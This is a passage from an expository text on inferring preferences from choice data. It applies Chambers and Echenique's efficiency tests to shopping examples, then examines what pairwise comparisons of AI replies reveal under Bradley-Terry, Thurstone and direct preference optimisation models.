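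Suppose Jill, whose four shopping trips are on record, now has four kilos of beans, (0, 4), and her neighbour Omar has one kilo of rice, (1, 0). Jill's purchases showed that she is indifferent between (0, 4) and (1, 2), so she would give up to two kilos of beans for a kilo of rice. Whether a trade would help depends on how many beans Omar wants for his rice. If nobody has observed his choices, we can't rule out that he wants three kilos, which is more than Jill would give.

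But suppose Omar once bought a kilo of beans when rice and beans each cost a dollar a kilo. A kilo of beans is then at least as good for him as the kilo of rice he has now, so trading his rice for one of Jill's four kilos of beans would not make him worse off. The trade would leave Jill with one kilo of rice and three of beans, which every increasing, concave utility function that fits her purchases ranks above four kilos of beans. The planner can therefore conclude that the original allocation is inefficient without knowing either person's utility function.

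### Empirical domination

Chambers and Echenique generalise this reasoning with besting, the relation that records what one person's purchases imply about two bundles. An allocation y empirically dominates an allocation x if

- y uses no more of any good in total than x does,
- each person's bundle in y bests that person's bundle in x, and
- at least one person's bundle in y strictly bests the one in x.

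Pareto domination has the same form, with each person's utility function in place of besting. Their main result, Theorem 3, applies when some increasing utility function fits each person's purchases. It states that the following three conditions are equivalent:

1. The allocation x is Pareto efficient for some increasing, explicitly quasiconcave utility functions that fit the purchases.
2. The allocation x is Pareto efficient for some increasing, concave utility functions that fit the purchases.
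3. No allocation empirically dominates x.

A utility function is quasiconcave if it represents a convex preference. It is explicitly quasiconcave if, whenever two bundles differ in utility, a mixture of them is also strictly better than the worse one. This property depends only on how the person ranks bundles, while concavity also depends on the utility numbers assigned to them. Because the first two conditions are equivalent, the stronger requirement of concavity doesn't exclude any more allocations.

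One half of the theorem is easy. Let a profile assign one admissible utility function to each person. If y empirically dominates x, then y is at least as good for everyone and better for someone under every profile that fits the choices, so x is inefficient under all of them. The other half is more surprising. It implies that if x is inefficient under every such profile, then a single alternative improves on x under all of them, rather than different alternatives under different profiles.

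Carroll (2010), in *An Efficiency Theorem for Incompletely Known Preferences*, proves a similar theorem for lotteries over a finite set of policies, and gives an example in which the equivalence fails. A planner must choose between two policies for one person. The planner knows that she isn't indifferent between them, but not which one she prefers, and considers tossing a coin. Any other lottery makes one policy more likely, so it is worse than the toss if she prefers the less likely one. No alternative is therefore certain to be better than the toss. Yet she would be better off getting the policy she prefers for sure, whichever it is, so the toss is inefficient under every utility function she could have.

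Carroll's theorem avoids this by requiring, among other things, that the set of possible utility functions be convex, meaning that any weighted average of two possible functions is also possible. The coin-toss example violates this condition because averaging a function that favours one policy with one that favours the other equally strongly gives indifference, which the planner has ruled out.

Carlier and Dana (2011), in *Pareto optima and equilibria when preferences are incompletely known*, give a similar example in which two people share a risk. The planner knows the formula for the second person's utility, except for the number that measures risk aversion. Whatever that number is, efficient sharing makes each person's share a linear function of the total. A curved sharing rule can therefore be inefficient for every value of the number, even though no single alternative makes both people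 better off for all values.

The increasing, concave functions that fit a person's purchases form a convex set. If an average of two such functions ranks a bundle above the one she bought, at least one of the two functions does too. That bundle must therefore have cost more than the one she bought, so the average also fits her purchases.

### One set of prices for everyone

Chambers and Echenique prove the harder half of the theorem by looking for prices that support the allocation. At such prices, any bundle that a person likes better than her own costs more than her own, and any bundle she likes equally well costs at least as much. An alternative allocation that helped someone and hurt nobody would therefore cost more in total than the current one. But it can't cost more, because it has to use no more of any good, so no such alternative exists. Nobody needs to have actually traded at these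 prices.

The planner can therefore treat the proposed allocation as one extra shopping trip for each person, with everyone facing the same unknown prices $q$. The allocation passes if some $q$ keeps every person's extended record consistent with utility maximisation. Write $x_i$ for the bundle proposed for person $i$ and $u_i$ for its utility, and $x_i^t$ and $u_i^t$ for the bundle that person bought on trip $t$ and its utility. The extra trip adds inequalities of the form

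$$u_i^t \le u_i + q \cdot (x_i^t - x_i).$$

Afriat's inequalities multiply the prices by $\lambda$, the value of an extra dollar. Here both $\lambda$ and the prices would be unknown, so their product would make the system nonlinear. But the unit of each person's utility is arbitrary, so Chambers and Echenique rescale it to make $\lambda$ equal to 1 on the extra trip. The system is then linear, and a computer can solve it efficiently.

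For Jill at (0, 4) and Omar at (1, 0), with Omar's one purchase on record, two conditions settle the matter. Jill ranks (1, 2) at least as high as (0, 4), so (1, 2) can't be cheaper at the new prices. If it were, her having (0, 4) would reveal that she strictly prefers it. Omar ranks a kilo of beans at least as high as a kilo of rice, so beans can't be cheaper than rice. With $q_r$ and $q_b$ for the two prices, the conditions are

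$$q_r - 2q_b \ge 0 \quad\text{and}\quad q_b - q_r \ge 0.$$

Rice must cost at least twice as much as beans but no more than beans. Both conditions hold only if both prices are zero, so no supporting prices exist.

As with Varian's inequalities, weighting these conditions and adding them produces a contradiction. Two thirds of Jill's condition plus Omar's gives $-(q_r + q_b)/3 \ge 0$, which is impossible for prices that are not both zero. The weights also describe a trade in which Jill moves two thirds of the way from (0, 4) to (1, 2) and Omar moves all the way from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Neither is worse off, and a third of a kilo of each good remains. If Jill gets the remainder, she has (1, 3), and the result is the one-for-one swap. Chambers and Echenique prove that whenever the search for common prices fails, the weights that show the failure also supply an allocation that empirically dominates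 the proposed one.

### What an allocation shows by passing

Now suppose Jill has four kilos of rice, (4, 0), Omar has one kilo of beans, (0, 1), and his single purchase is still on record. This allocation passes the test. One set of supporting prices is one dollar for rice and three dollars for beans.

We can check this using the utility function $r + 3b$ for Omar, which fits his purchase, and the function $u_{\text{rice}}$ from Jill's shopping trips. Omar's beans cost three dollars, and any bundle with a higher utility for him costs more than that. Jill's rice costs four dollars and gives her a utility of 1. A bundle can give her a higher utility only if $r + 2b$ exceeds 4, and any such bundle costs more than four dollars when beans cost three dollars. The allocation is therefore efficient for these two functions.

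But Omar's purchase fits the function $r + b$ just as well, because he could have been indifferent between the two goods. Trading his beans to Jill for 1.5 kilos of rice would then raise his utility from 1 to 1.5. Jill would have (2.5, 1) after the trade, and her utility under $u_{\text{rice}}$ would also rise from 1 to 1.5. So the original allocation is efficient for the first pair of functions but inefficient for this one, and the planner's data fit both pairs.

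An allocation that fails the test is inefficient for every admissible profile of utilities. Passing shows only that the allocation is efficient for at least one profile, and perhaps for no others, so the test can't certify that a proposal is efficient for the group's actual utilities. Chambers and Echenique describe this indeterminacy as perhaps their main limitation.

An allocation also passes more easily when there are fewer data. Without Omar's purchase, even the allocation that gives him (1, 0) and Jill (0, 4) passes, because Omar might have the utility function $2r + b$ and Jill might have $u_{\text{beans}}$. Prices of two dollars for rice and one dollar for beans would then support the allocation.

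Bachmann (2006), in *Testable Implications of Pareto Efficiency and Individual Rationality*, shows that efficiency by itself rules out only throwing goods away when the planner sees what people start with and what they end up consuming, but no prices. Chambers and Echenique explain that everyone might have the same linear utility function, such as total kilos of food. Any transfer would then take from one person exactly what it gives to another, so every allocation that uses up the food would be efficient. A slight change to the functions makes them smooth and strictly concave without changing the conclusion.

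Bachmann obtains real restrictions by adding individual rationality, which means that nobody ends up worse off than with the goods they brought. What people end up with then tells us something about their preferences. For example, say Omar starts one day with two kilos of rice and trades them for one kilo of beans, and starts the next day with two kilos of beans and trades them for one kilo of rice. He must like one kilo of beans at least as much as two kilos of rice, and one kilo of rice at least as much as two kilos of beans. Both can't be true if he always wants more of each good.

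### Allocations that pass separately but not together

A planner may need to assess several allocations for the same people. If any of them fails when tested alone, they can't all be efficient. But Chambers and Echenique show that every allocation can pass separately even when no single profile of utilities makes them all efficient.

The paper's example uses Jill's four trips. In the first allocation, Omar has (1, 0) and Jill has (0, 4). In the second, Omar has (0, 1) and Jill has (4, 0). Both allocations pass the efficiency test because the example has no data on Omar.

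The first allocation is efficient only if Omar strictly prefers a kilo of rice to a kilo of beans. Otherwise the one-for-one swap would leave him no worse off and give Jill (1, 3), which she prefers to (0, 4). The second is efficient only if he strictly prefers a kilo of beans to a kilo of rice. Otherwise the reverse swap would leave him no worse off and give Jill (3, 1), which she prefers to (4, 0) by the same reasoning. He can't strictly prefer each to the other, so at least one of the two allocations is inefficient, and the planner can't tell which.

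The linear method doesn't work here because each allocation adds an extra trip with its own unknown prices. An extra dollar may be worth different amounts to Omar on the two trips, and rescaling his utility can set only one of those amounts to 1. Chambers and Echenique have an exact linear test for any number of allocations when utility is quasilinear, meaning that an extra dollar is worth the same to a person whatever else she has. Without that assumption, they can't say how often every allocation in a set would pass individually but the set would fail as a whole.

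### The size of the waste

In 1951 the economist Gerard Debreu proposed a measure of how inefficient an allocation is. His coefficient of resource utilisation is the smallest share of the group's total resources that could keep everyone as well off as they are now. A coefficient of 1 means the allocation is efficient, while 0.9 means the group could manage with a tenth less of everything.

The coefficient depends on people's utilities, so choice data generally give a range for it. In the allocation that failed the test, Omar has (1, 0) and Jill has (0, 4), for a total of one kilo of rice and four of beans. Omar's purchase is on record. Every increasing, concave utility function that fits Jill's purchases ranks any mixture of (0, 4) and (1, 2) at least as high as (0, 4). It also ranks (0, 4) above anything that would have cost her less than four dollars on her first two trips. These two facts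 determine what Jill needs.

Omar's needs are less certain. A kilo of beans would be enough to replace his rice, but a smaller amount might do.

| Omar's utility function | Beans he needs to replace his rice | What Jill then needs | Debreu's coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| $r + b$ | 1 kilo | (5/6, 7/3) | 5/6 |
| $r + 3b$ | 1/3 kilo | (13/18, 23/9) | 13/18 |
| $b$ | none | (2/3, 8/3) | 2/3 |

The first and last rows are the extremes, so the data show that the two of them could give up at least a sixth of their food, and perhaps as much as a third, and still be as well off as they are now.

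Chambers and Echenique give two general bounds for an allocation made up of bundles that people were observed buying. Both use the utility functions that Afriat's formula produces from the data. The lower bound counts a bundle as good enough for someone if at least one of these functions gives it at least as much utility as her current bundle, while the upper bound requires this of all of them. The lower bound holds for every profile of increasing, concave utility functions that fits the data, but they prove the upper bound only for functions from Afriat's formula.

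### Whether the winners could compensate the losers

Most real policies hurt somebody, so they are not Pareto improvements. Under a criterion associated with Nicholas Kaldor, a policy is judged by whether the people who gain from it could compensate those who lose. In Chambers and Echenique's version, the existing allocation weakly Kaldor dominates the new one if no division of the new total of goods would be a Pareto improvement on the existing allocation, in which case the policy cannot be defended on compensation grounds.

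Suppose Jill has (4, 0) and Omar has (0, 1), and a policy would replace one of their four kilos of rice with 0.4 kilos of beans. The new total is (3, 1.4). If Omar's utility is $r + b$, he would accept a kilo of rice in place of his beans. Jill would then have (2, 1.4), and her utility under $u_{\text{rice}}$ would rise from 1 to 1.4. But if Omar's utility is $r + 3b$, no division of the new total is an improvement for the two of them. With rice at one dollar a kilo and beans at two, their current bundles cost six dollars together, and an improvement would have to cost more, but the new total costs only 5.80 dollars. We can't tell from the recorded purchases whether compensation is possible.

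Chambers and Echenique give a condition under which some fitting profile makes a policy indefensible in this sense. Write $X$ for the current total of goods and $Y$ for the new one. The condition is that, for every number $\kappa \ge 0$, no division of the total

$$X + \kappa\,(Y - X)$$

gives everyone a bundle that bests their current one, and strictly bests it for at least one person. Setting $\kappa$ to 1 gives the new total itself. The condition also covers smaller and larger moves in the same direction, because the proof looks for prices that support the current allocation and at which the new total costs no more than the old.

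If the condition holds, the winners can't compensate the losers under at least one profile of utility functions that fits the observed choices. If it fails, the planner still can't conclude that compensation is possible, because a total that costs more at the supporting prices may contain too little of the goods needed to leave no one worse off.

### Knowing that an improvement exists without knowing which

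When an allocation of goods fails Chambers and Echenique's test, the planner also learns a specific alternative that is better under every profile of utility functions that fits the choices. In markets with risk, a planner may know that an improvement exists without knowing how to achieve it. John Geanakoplos and Herakles Polemarchakis showed in 1986 that when people face risks they can't insure against, redistributing their assets can typically make everyone better off. Carvajal and Polemarchakis (2008), in *Identification of Pareto-improving policies*, ask whether market data can reveal such a redistribution.

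In a simplified example of the difficulty, Omar and Jill don't know whether next year will be dry or wet. They can trade only a bond that pays one dollar in either case. A planner is considering redistributing bonds, which would also change next year's prices for goods. Overall, this would move a dollar's worth of purchasing power from Jill to Omar if the year is dry, and from Omar to Jill if it is wet. The table gives two possibilities for what an extra dollar in each kind of year is worth to each of them, taking into account how likely that kind of year is.

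| | Omar: dry, wet | Jill: dry, wet | Effect on Omar | Effect on Jill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First possibility | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 2 − 1 = 1 | −1 + 2 = 1 |
| Second possibility | 1, 2 | 2, 1 | 1 − 2 = −1 | −2 + 1 = −1 |

The policy helps both people in the first case and hurts both in the second. Each values the bond at 3 in both cases, so the bond market looks the same. Their purchases of goods look the same too, because multiplying all of a person's utilities in dry years by a constant doesn't change what she buys in a dry year. The opposite redistribution would help both people in the second case, so, as with the coin toss, the planner knows that an improvement exists but not which one it is.

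Carvajal and Polemarchakis prove several versions of this result. If the planner sees only asset prices and who holds which assets, for almost any redistribution another economy fits the same data and reverses the effect on every person. Even if the planner sees all prices and quantities along one history, including those for events that never happened, other preferences fit equally well and reverse the sign of the sum of everyone's gains and losses. A policy that helps everyone under the first set of preferences must then hurt at least one person under the second.

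The result is weaker when the planner has observed several equilibria of the same economy, because the alternative preferences must then fit all of them. In this case, Carvajal and Polemarchakis need a further condition on the data, which they show some data sets meet. Earlier work found that, under regularity conditions, preferences can be recovered from a continuous range of equilibria, but no finite data set contains such a range.

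They conclude that where identification fails, inefficiency is less of an objection to markets, because a planner can't learn from market data how to improve on them. They leave open whether some mechanism could get people to reveal the missing information. In the example, offering Omar a choice between a dollar in a dry year and a dollar in a wet one would be enough to reveal it, but trading in the bond never gives him that choice.

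## What comparisons of AI outputs identify

When Jill buys a bundle of goods, she ranks it against everything else she could have bought for the same money, but when she marks reply A as better than reply B, she ranks only those two replies. The results on purchases also rely on prices, on the assumption that more is better, and on the possibility of mixing bundles, and these have few equivalents for written replies.

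### Labels without prices or budgets

Prices show how much of one good a shopper would give up for another. They also limit how strongly she can prefer one bundle to another, because Afriat's inequalities bound the difference in utility by the value to her of the extra money the preferred bundle would cost. A person who compares AI replies has no budget, so her labels don't provide such bounds.

Chambers and Echenique extend what purchases reveal by assuming that people like mixtures. That assumption is also hard to apply to replies. The midpoint of two bundles of rice and beans is another bundle, but two replies have no midpoint, and pasting half of one onto half of the other would probably produce something worse than both. A policy can instead mix replies by giving each with some probability, but labellers don't normally compare gambles of that kind.

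That leaves transitivity, which lets an observer link comparisons into chains. The labels and everything that follows from these chains make up the labels' transitive closure. Without further assumptions, this closure is all an observer can learn about her ranking from the labels.

In most training data, the comparisons don't form chains. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) points out that developers typically compare each reply only once, so N replies yield N/2 comparisons. With two replies to each of 5,000 prompts, the developer gets 5,000 separate rankings of two replies, with no links between them. Some ranking will fit these labels whatever the labellers answer, because labels can contradict each other only if the comparisons form a loop. Public leaderboards that rank whole models have many more comparisons per item. One described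 in the paper has more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models.

Labellers also compare two replies to the same prompt, so their labels don't show how important one prompt is relative to another. For example, labellers never judge whether a better answer about medication matters more than a better-written birthday message.

### Why order alone cannot pick the best model

Whitfill and Slocum prove that more labels of the same kind cannot close this gap. They consider a single developer's preferences over whole models, which excludes disagreement between people. These preferences are complete and transitive and obey expected utility theory. A training algorithm receives an arbitrarily long list of comparisons, each recording which of two replies to a prompt is better, and must then choose one model from a feasible set. They show that no algorithm chooses a most preferred model for every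 feasible set and every preference of this kind.

Their example of the medical fix and the two smaller gains in style shows why. The table shows two developers who value these improvements differently.

| | Value of the medical fix | Value of the two style gains | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer 1 | 100 | 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 | the one with the medical fix |
| Developer 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 | the one with better style |

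Both developers prefer the corrected reply on the medical prompt and the more polished reply on every other prompt, so they give identical labels. An algorithm given these labels chooses the same model for both developers, and that model is wrong for one of them.

The two preferences in Whitfill and Slocum's proof also give the same ranking of all gambles between replies to the same prompt. Jill's choices between B and a gamble on A or C would reveal the relative sizes of the gaps between those three replies, but not how a gap on this prompt compares with a gap on another.

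To make this precise, write $r(x, y)$ for the reward of reply $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model $\pi$ gives that reply. Under the assumptions of the theorem, the developer ranks models by

$$V(\pi) = \sum_x \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x, y).$$

Whitfill and Slocum show that two reward functions $r$ and $r'$ represent the same preference over models exactly when

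$$r'(x, y) = a\, r(x, y) + b(x)$$

for some positive number $a$ and some constants $b(x)$. The constant may differ from prompt to prompt, but $a$ must be the same for all of them. Gambles within each prompt would leave a separate multiplier for every prompt. For a thousand prompts, this means 999 relative scales that the developer still doesn't know.

The theorem matters only if the developer has to accept worse replies to some prompts to get better replies to others. If one feasible model gave the best reply to every prompt, order alone would be enough to find it. Whitfill and Slocum therefore looked for such trade-offs in a real training run. They followed 100 held-out examples and found that the training loss, which measures how badly the model fits the labels, fell overall but rose on 27% of the prompts. This suggests that real training involves these trade-offs, though a higher loss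 on a prompt doesn't necessarily mean a worse reply. The theorem also shows only that algorithms using order alone can choose badly for some preference, not how often they do so in practice.

### From choice frequencies to reward differences

Developers usually treat labels as more than a bare order. They assume that people sometimes pick the worse reply, and do so more often when the two replies are close in quality. How often a reply wins is then evidence of how much better it is. The Bradley-Terry model makes this exact:

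$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

Sun and colleagues set out assumptions that lead to this formula. Every reply has a fixed true value. Each labeller misjudges each value by some amount and picks the reply that seems better to her. The difference between her two errors follows a logistic distribution (a bell-shaped curve with heavier tails than the normal distribution) with the same spread for every pair of replies.

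We can turn the formula around to get rewards from frequencies. The odds that A beats B are the probability that it wins divided by the probability that it loses, and the difference in reward is the natural logarithm of the odds:

$$r_A - r_B = \log \frac{P(\text{A beats B})}{1 - P(\text{A beats B})}.$$

Suppose that in a very large number of comparisons, A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 95% of the time.

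| Pair | Frequency | Odds | Difference in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 73% | 2.70 | 0.995 |
| B over C | 95% | 19 | 2.944 |
| A over C | 98.1% (predicted) | 51.4 | 3.939 |

We can fill in the last row even if nobody has compared A with C. Reward differences add along a chain, so odds multiply, and 2.70 times 19 is about 51.4. This prediction is much stronger than transitivity, which implies only that A is better than C. Rawat (2026) notes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that the Bradley-Terry model is therefore stricter than GARP, the axiom that rules out contradictory loops in purchases.

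If we set the utility of C at 0 and that of A at 1, the utility of B is 2.944/3.939, or 0.7475. Jill should therefore prefer B to a gamble between A and C if the chance of A is below 0.7475. Here we also assume that the reward governing how often she picks a reply is the utility she would use to evaluate gambles. We can't test this assumption with her labels, because they contain no choices between gambles.

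The model also puts different prompts on a common scale, because it assumes that errors have the same spread on every prompt. If the values in the medical example were rewards in a Bradley-Terry model, a style gain of 0.2 would win 55% of the time and the medical fix would win almost always. A developer who knew these frequencies could tell which improvement mattered more.

Frequencies yield reward differences only between replies linked by a chain of comparisons. Suppose labellers also compare two more replies to the same prompt, D and E, with each other but never with A, B or C. The developer can work out the reward difference between D and E, but D might be better than A or worse than C. One well-measured comparison between the two groups, such as B against D, would fix their relative position.

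A reward model can bridge such gaps without a direct link by assuming that similar replies have similar rewards. In the simplest version, which Liu and colleagues describe, the reward is a weighted sum of features of the reply. The labels then reveal a feature's weight only if the feature differs between the replies in a pair. If both replies in every pair were equally long, for example, any weight on length would fit the labels equally well. Less formally, Zhao (2026) warns in *From Approximation to Emergence* that if the rejected replies are all obviously bad, a model may learn coarse lessons about format or refusals but little about subtle differences in truthfulness.

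### The unknown constant on each prompt

Comparisons within a prompt never reveal the overall level of reward on that prompt. If we add 5 to the rewards of outputs A, B and C, every difference between them stays the same, and so does every probability in the Bradley-Terry model. We can add a different constant on each prompt without changing any predicted label.

This constant doesn't affect which policy is best. When a developer compares two models, the constant adds the same amount to both totals, because each model gives exactly one reply to each prompt. The same is true when training includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The usual penalty is based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, use a known formula for the best policy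 under this penalty:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, and $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt $x$ sum to one. Suppose the starting model gives A, B and C with probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50%, and $\beta$ is 1. If we set the reward of C to 0, each output's factor $e^r$ equals its odds against C in the previous table.

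| Reply | Starting probability | $e^r$ | Product | Trained probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 51.4 | 10.27 | 62% |
| B | 0.30 | 19 | 5.70 | 35% |
| C | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 3% |

Adding 5 to all three rewards multiplies every product and their sum by about 148, so the trained probabilities don't change.

Direct preference optimisation, the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, relies on this fact. Solving the formula for the reward gives

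$$r(x, y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) + \log Z(x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

The term $\log Z(x)$ is very hard to compute for a language model, because it requires summing over every possible reply. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we subtract the reward of one reply from that of another. The developer can therefore fit the policy directly to the labels, without a separate reward model. In the example, training multiplies the probability of A by 3.12 and that of B by 1.15. The ratio of these factors is 2.70, which is also the odds that A beats B.

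Comparing the rewards implied by this method across prompts can still be misleading. In Rawat's example, an operator decides whether to keep or replace an engine. The engine's mileage corresponds to the prompt, and the two actions correspond to replies.

| Mileage | Action | True reward | Recovered reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Keep | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Low | Replace | −0.50 | −1.26 |
| High | Keep | 0.20 | 0.30 |
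| High | Replace | −0.50 | −0.40 |

The recovered rewards give the correct differences between keeping and replacing an engine, 1.5 at low mileage and 0.7 at high mileage. But they wrongly rank keeping a high-mileage engine above keeping a low-mileage one. This error is harmless if the operator only has to choose an action at a given mileage, but it could do harm if someone used the rewards to plan ahead, because today's action affects tomorrow's mileage.

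Comparisons also leave open a constant for each unconnected group of replies within a prompt, but this constant affects the policy for that prompt. If no comparison links D and E to A, B and C, raising the rewards of D and E by the same amount would move probability towards them and away from the other three.

Sun and colleagues argue that labellers could also compare replies to different prompts. These tend to differ more in quality than replies to the same prompt, so the better one is easier to spot. They prove that, under some assumptions about how quality varies, such comparisons give a higher share of correct labels on average.

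These comparisons would link the constants of different prompts. They could also help determine the relative scales. A developer needs these scales, but not the constants, to choose between models. Suppose labellers rank the correct medical reply above a polished birthday message, and a clumsy birthday message above the dangerous medical reply. Both birthday messages then fall between the two medical replies, so the gap in value between the medical replies must be larger. Such rankings would require labellers to judge all four replies on a single scale of value, and it isn't obvious that people can say whether a correct dose for one user is better than a well-written greeting for another.

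### One label per pair

The calculations so far assumed that the developer knows how often A beats B. Whitfill and Slocum object that real datasets typically contain only one comparison of any two replies, which can't reveal a frequency. If A won that comparison, its true chance of winning could be 55% or 99%. A Bradley-Terry model with a separate score for each reply would always fit this single label better if the gap between the scores were larger, so no finite gap fits best.

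Reward models avoid this problem by pooling comparisons of similar replies. The network represents each prompt and reply as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and computes the reward from it. Sun and colleagues prove that this can work even though each reply appears only once. If the Bradley-Terry model is correct and the true reward is a sufficiently smooth function of the embedding, the estimated reward differences approach the true ones over most of the range of embeddings as comparisons are added.

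However, pooling changes what the frequencies mean. Suppose a developer has 100 pairs in which one reply admits uncertainty and the other doesn't, and labellers prefer the uncertain reply in 73 of them. The uncertain reply may be slightly better in every pair, with a 73% chance of winning each time, or it may be much better in 73 pairs and much worse in the other 27. If the embedding doesn't distinguish the two groups, the reward model will give uncertain replies the same modest advantage in both cases.

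The frequency can also reflect differences between labellers. In Sun and colleagues' version of the model, each labeller would always give the same answer to the same question, and the randomness comes from which labeller sees it. A frequency of 73% is then the share of labellers who prefer A, which need not match the strength of any one person's preference.

Whitfill and Slocum also doubt that choice frequencies would measure importance, even if the developer knew them exactly. They compare an improvement that removes an obvious spelling mistake with one that replaces dangerous medical advice with accurate advice. Labellers would choose the improved reply nearly 100% of the time in both cases, so the Bradley-Terry model would treat the improvements as equally important.

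Large gaps in reward are hard to measure, partly because frequencies close to 100% are hard to estimate. A reply that wins 99% of the time has a lead of 4.6 in reward, while one that wins 99.9% of the time has a lead of 6.9, and it takes thousands of comparisons to tell these apart. For this reason, Sun and colleagues recommend comparing replies that are fairly close in reward. A developer could then measure a large gap in several small steps.

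But better measurement doesn't help if the errors differ between prompts. Suppose the accurate medical reply wins only 73% of the time, because many labellers can't tell which advice is right, and the reply without the spelling mistake wins 95% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the spelling correction would be about three times as valuable as the medical one. But if labellers' errors about the medical replies were ten times as large as their errors about the spelling replies, measured in units of value, the same win rates would imply a medical gap of 9.95 instead of 0.995, and the medical correction would be more than three times as valuable as the spelling one. Whitfill and Slocum conclude that developers should ask people directly how strong their preferences are, for instance by asking what an improvement is worth to them in money.

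### Logistic or normal noise

Even when the frequencies for a single prompt are known exactly, the conclusions depend on how the errors, or noise, are assumed to be distributed. Sun and colleagues describe an alternative to the Bradley-Terry model, proposed by the psychologist Louis Thurstone in 1927, in which the noise is normally distributed. The next table shows the results of applying both models to the frequencies of 73% and 95%.

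| | Logistic noise | Normal noise |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of A minus reward of B | 0.995 | 0.613 |
| Reward of B minus reward of C | 2.944 | 1.645 |
| Utility of B when C is 0 and A is 1 | 0.7475 | 0.7286 |
| Predicted frequency of A over C | 98.1% | 98.8% |

The rewards in the two columns are in different units, so only their ratios can be compared. If an assistant must choose between giving B for certain and taking a gamble with a 0.74 chance of A and a 0.26 chance of C, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.74. This is less than B's utility under logistic noise but more than B's utility under normal noise. Both models fit the two observed frequencies exactly, so further comparisons of A with B, or of B with C, would never show which option is better.

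Comparisons of A with C could in principle distinguish the two models, because the models predict different frequencies for that pair, but the difference is small. In 1,000 comparisons, C should win about 19 times under logistic noise and 12 times under normal noise, and a count of 15 or 16 could easily occur by chance under either.

A developer who keeps the wrong model will still get a score for every reply. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) describes one way to define Bradley-Terry scores when the model is wrong, which is to choose the scores whose differences best fit the observed log-odds by least squares. Suppose the noise is normal and the developer knows all three frequencies. The least-squares Bradley-Terry scores then imply that A beats B 76% of the time instead of 73%, and they put the utility of B at about 0.729. The extra comparison moves the wrong model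 towards the right answer about the gamble in this case, but this is not guaranteed in general.

The noise could also have a distribution other than logistic or normal. Suppose the developer assumes only that the noise has the same symmetric distribution for every pair and that a larger gap always means a higher frequency. The developer can then infer from the frequencies of 73% and 95% only that the gap between B and C is larger than the gap between A and B, so the utility of B could be anywhere between 0.5 and 1. Knowing how often A beats C doesn't narrow this range, because for any two gaps in that order, some noise distribution produces all three frequencies.

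### Learning the noise from more replies

Comparing more replies can narrow the range. If the noise has the same distribution for every pair, equal choice frequencies imply equal utility gaps, whatever that distribution is. Suppose the developer finds a reply F that loses to B 73% of the time and a reply G that loses to F 73% of the time. Each of these gaps equals the gap between A and B, so G is below B by exactly twice that gap.

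The developer can then compare G with C. If G wins exactly 73% of the time, C is three steps below B, and B's utility is three quarters. If G wins between 50% and 73% of the time, C is between two and three steps below B, and B's utility is between two thirds and three quarters. G would beat C 72% of the time under logistic noise and 66% of the time under normal noise, a difference that several hundred comparisons would usually reveal. Smaller steps would further narrow the range for B's utility.

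Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, proves that unlimited comparison data can identify the rewards up to a common scale and a constant for each prompt, even if the developer knows nothing about the noise in advance. The result requires prompts with at least three replies. Roughly, labellers must also compare all three pairs within enough groups of three replies that the reward gaps cover every size in the relevant range, including very small ones. The groups may come from different prompts, because the noise is the same on all of them. Kallus also develops training methods that don't assume a particular noise distribution.

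These results assume that the noise is the same for every pair. Kallus also considers a weaker assumption, that the noise can vary between pairs but the better reply always wins more than half the time. A frequency of 73% might then come from a small gap with little noise or a large gap with a lot of noise. Any reward function that ranks the better reply higher in every compared pair fits the data equally well, so the frequencies identify little beyond the order of the replies. Stronger conclusions are possible if the reward has a very simple form, such as a weighted sum of known features, but Kallus doubts that they extend to much more complex reward functions.

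For some purposes, the developer only needs to know the order of the replies. Sun and colleagues point out that an assistant that returns the highest-scoring of several candidate replies will make the same choice after any change that preserves the order of the scores. They therefore propose judging a reward model by whether it ranks replies correctly, not by whether it predicts how often each one wins a comparison. Their argument assumes only that labellers are more likely to be right when the difference in reward is larger, which holds for both logistic and normal noise.

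Training with a penalty does use the sizes of the gaps between rewards, but the noise assumption may have little effect. In the earlier example, assuming logistic noise led to a policy that produces A, B and C with probabilities of 62%, 35% and 3%. Assuming normal noise, with the rewards rescaled to keep the same gap between A and C, leads to 64%, 33% and 3%.

Larger errors about the noise can do more damage. Kallus tested this in simulations with ten possible replies to each prompt and known true rewards. The simulated labellers first followed the logistic model. Kallus then gradually changed the noise until small differences in reward hardly affected their choices. With 1,000 comparisons, direct preference optimisation performed well under logistic noise but earned less and less reward as the noise moved further from that model. A method that estimated the noise from the data did best throughout.

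Kallus found a similar pattern when training a small language model on 5,000 prompts, though with only four repetitions. Both experiments show that a wrong assumption about noise can lead to a worse policy. Because they used artificial labels, they don't show how far real labellers' choices depart from the logistic model.

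## When the remaining ambiguity changes what a trained system does

A developer can train a good assistant without knowing anyone's exact reward function. The unknown constant on each prompt and the overall scale of the rewards don't affect which policy earns the most reward. If the reward functions that fit the data differ only in these ways, the developer can pick any of them. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) extends this observation and gives a general test of whether ambiguity matters.

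### A test for harmless ambiguity

Suppose Jill has picked reply A over both B and C, which leaves the order of B and C open. If the assistant always returns the best of the three replies, this doesn't matter, because A is best either way. But when A is unavailable, the assistant has to choose between B and C, and Jill's choices don't show which is better.

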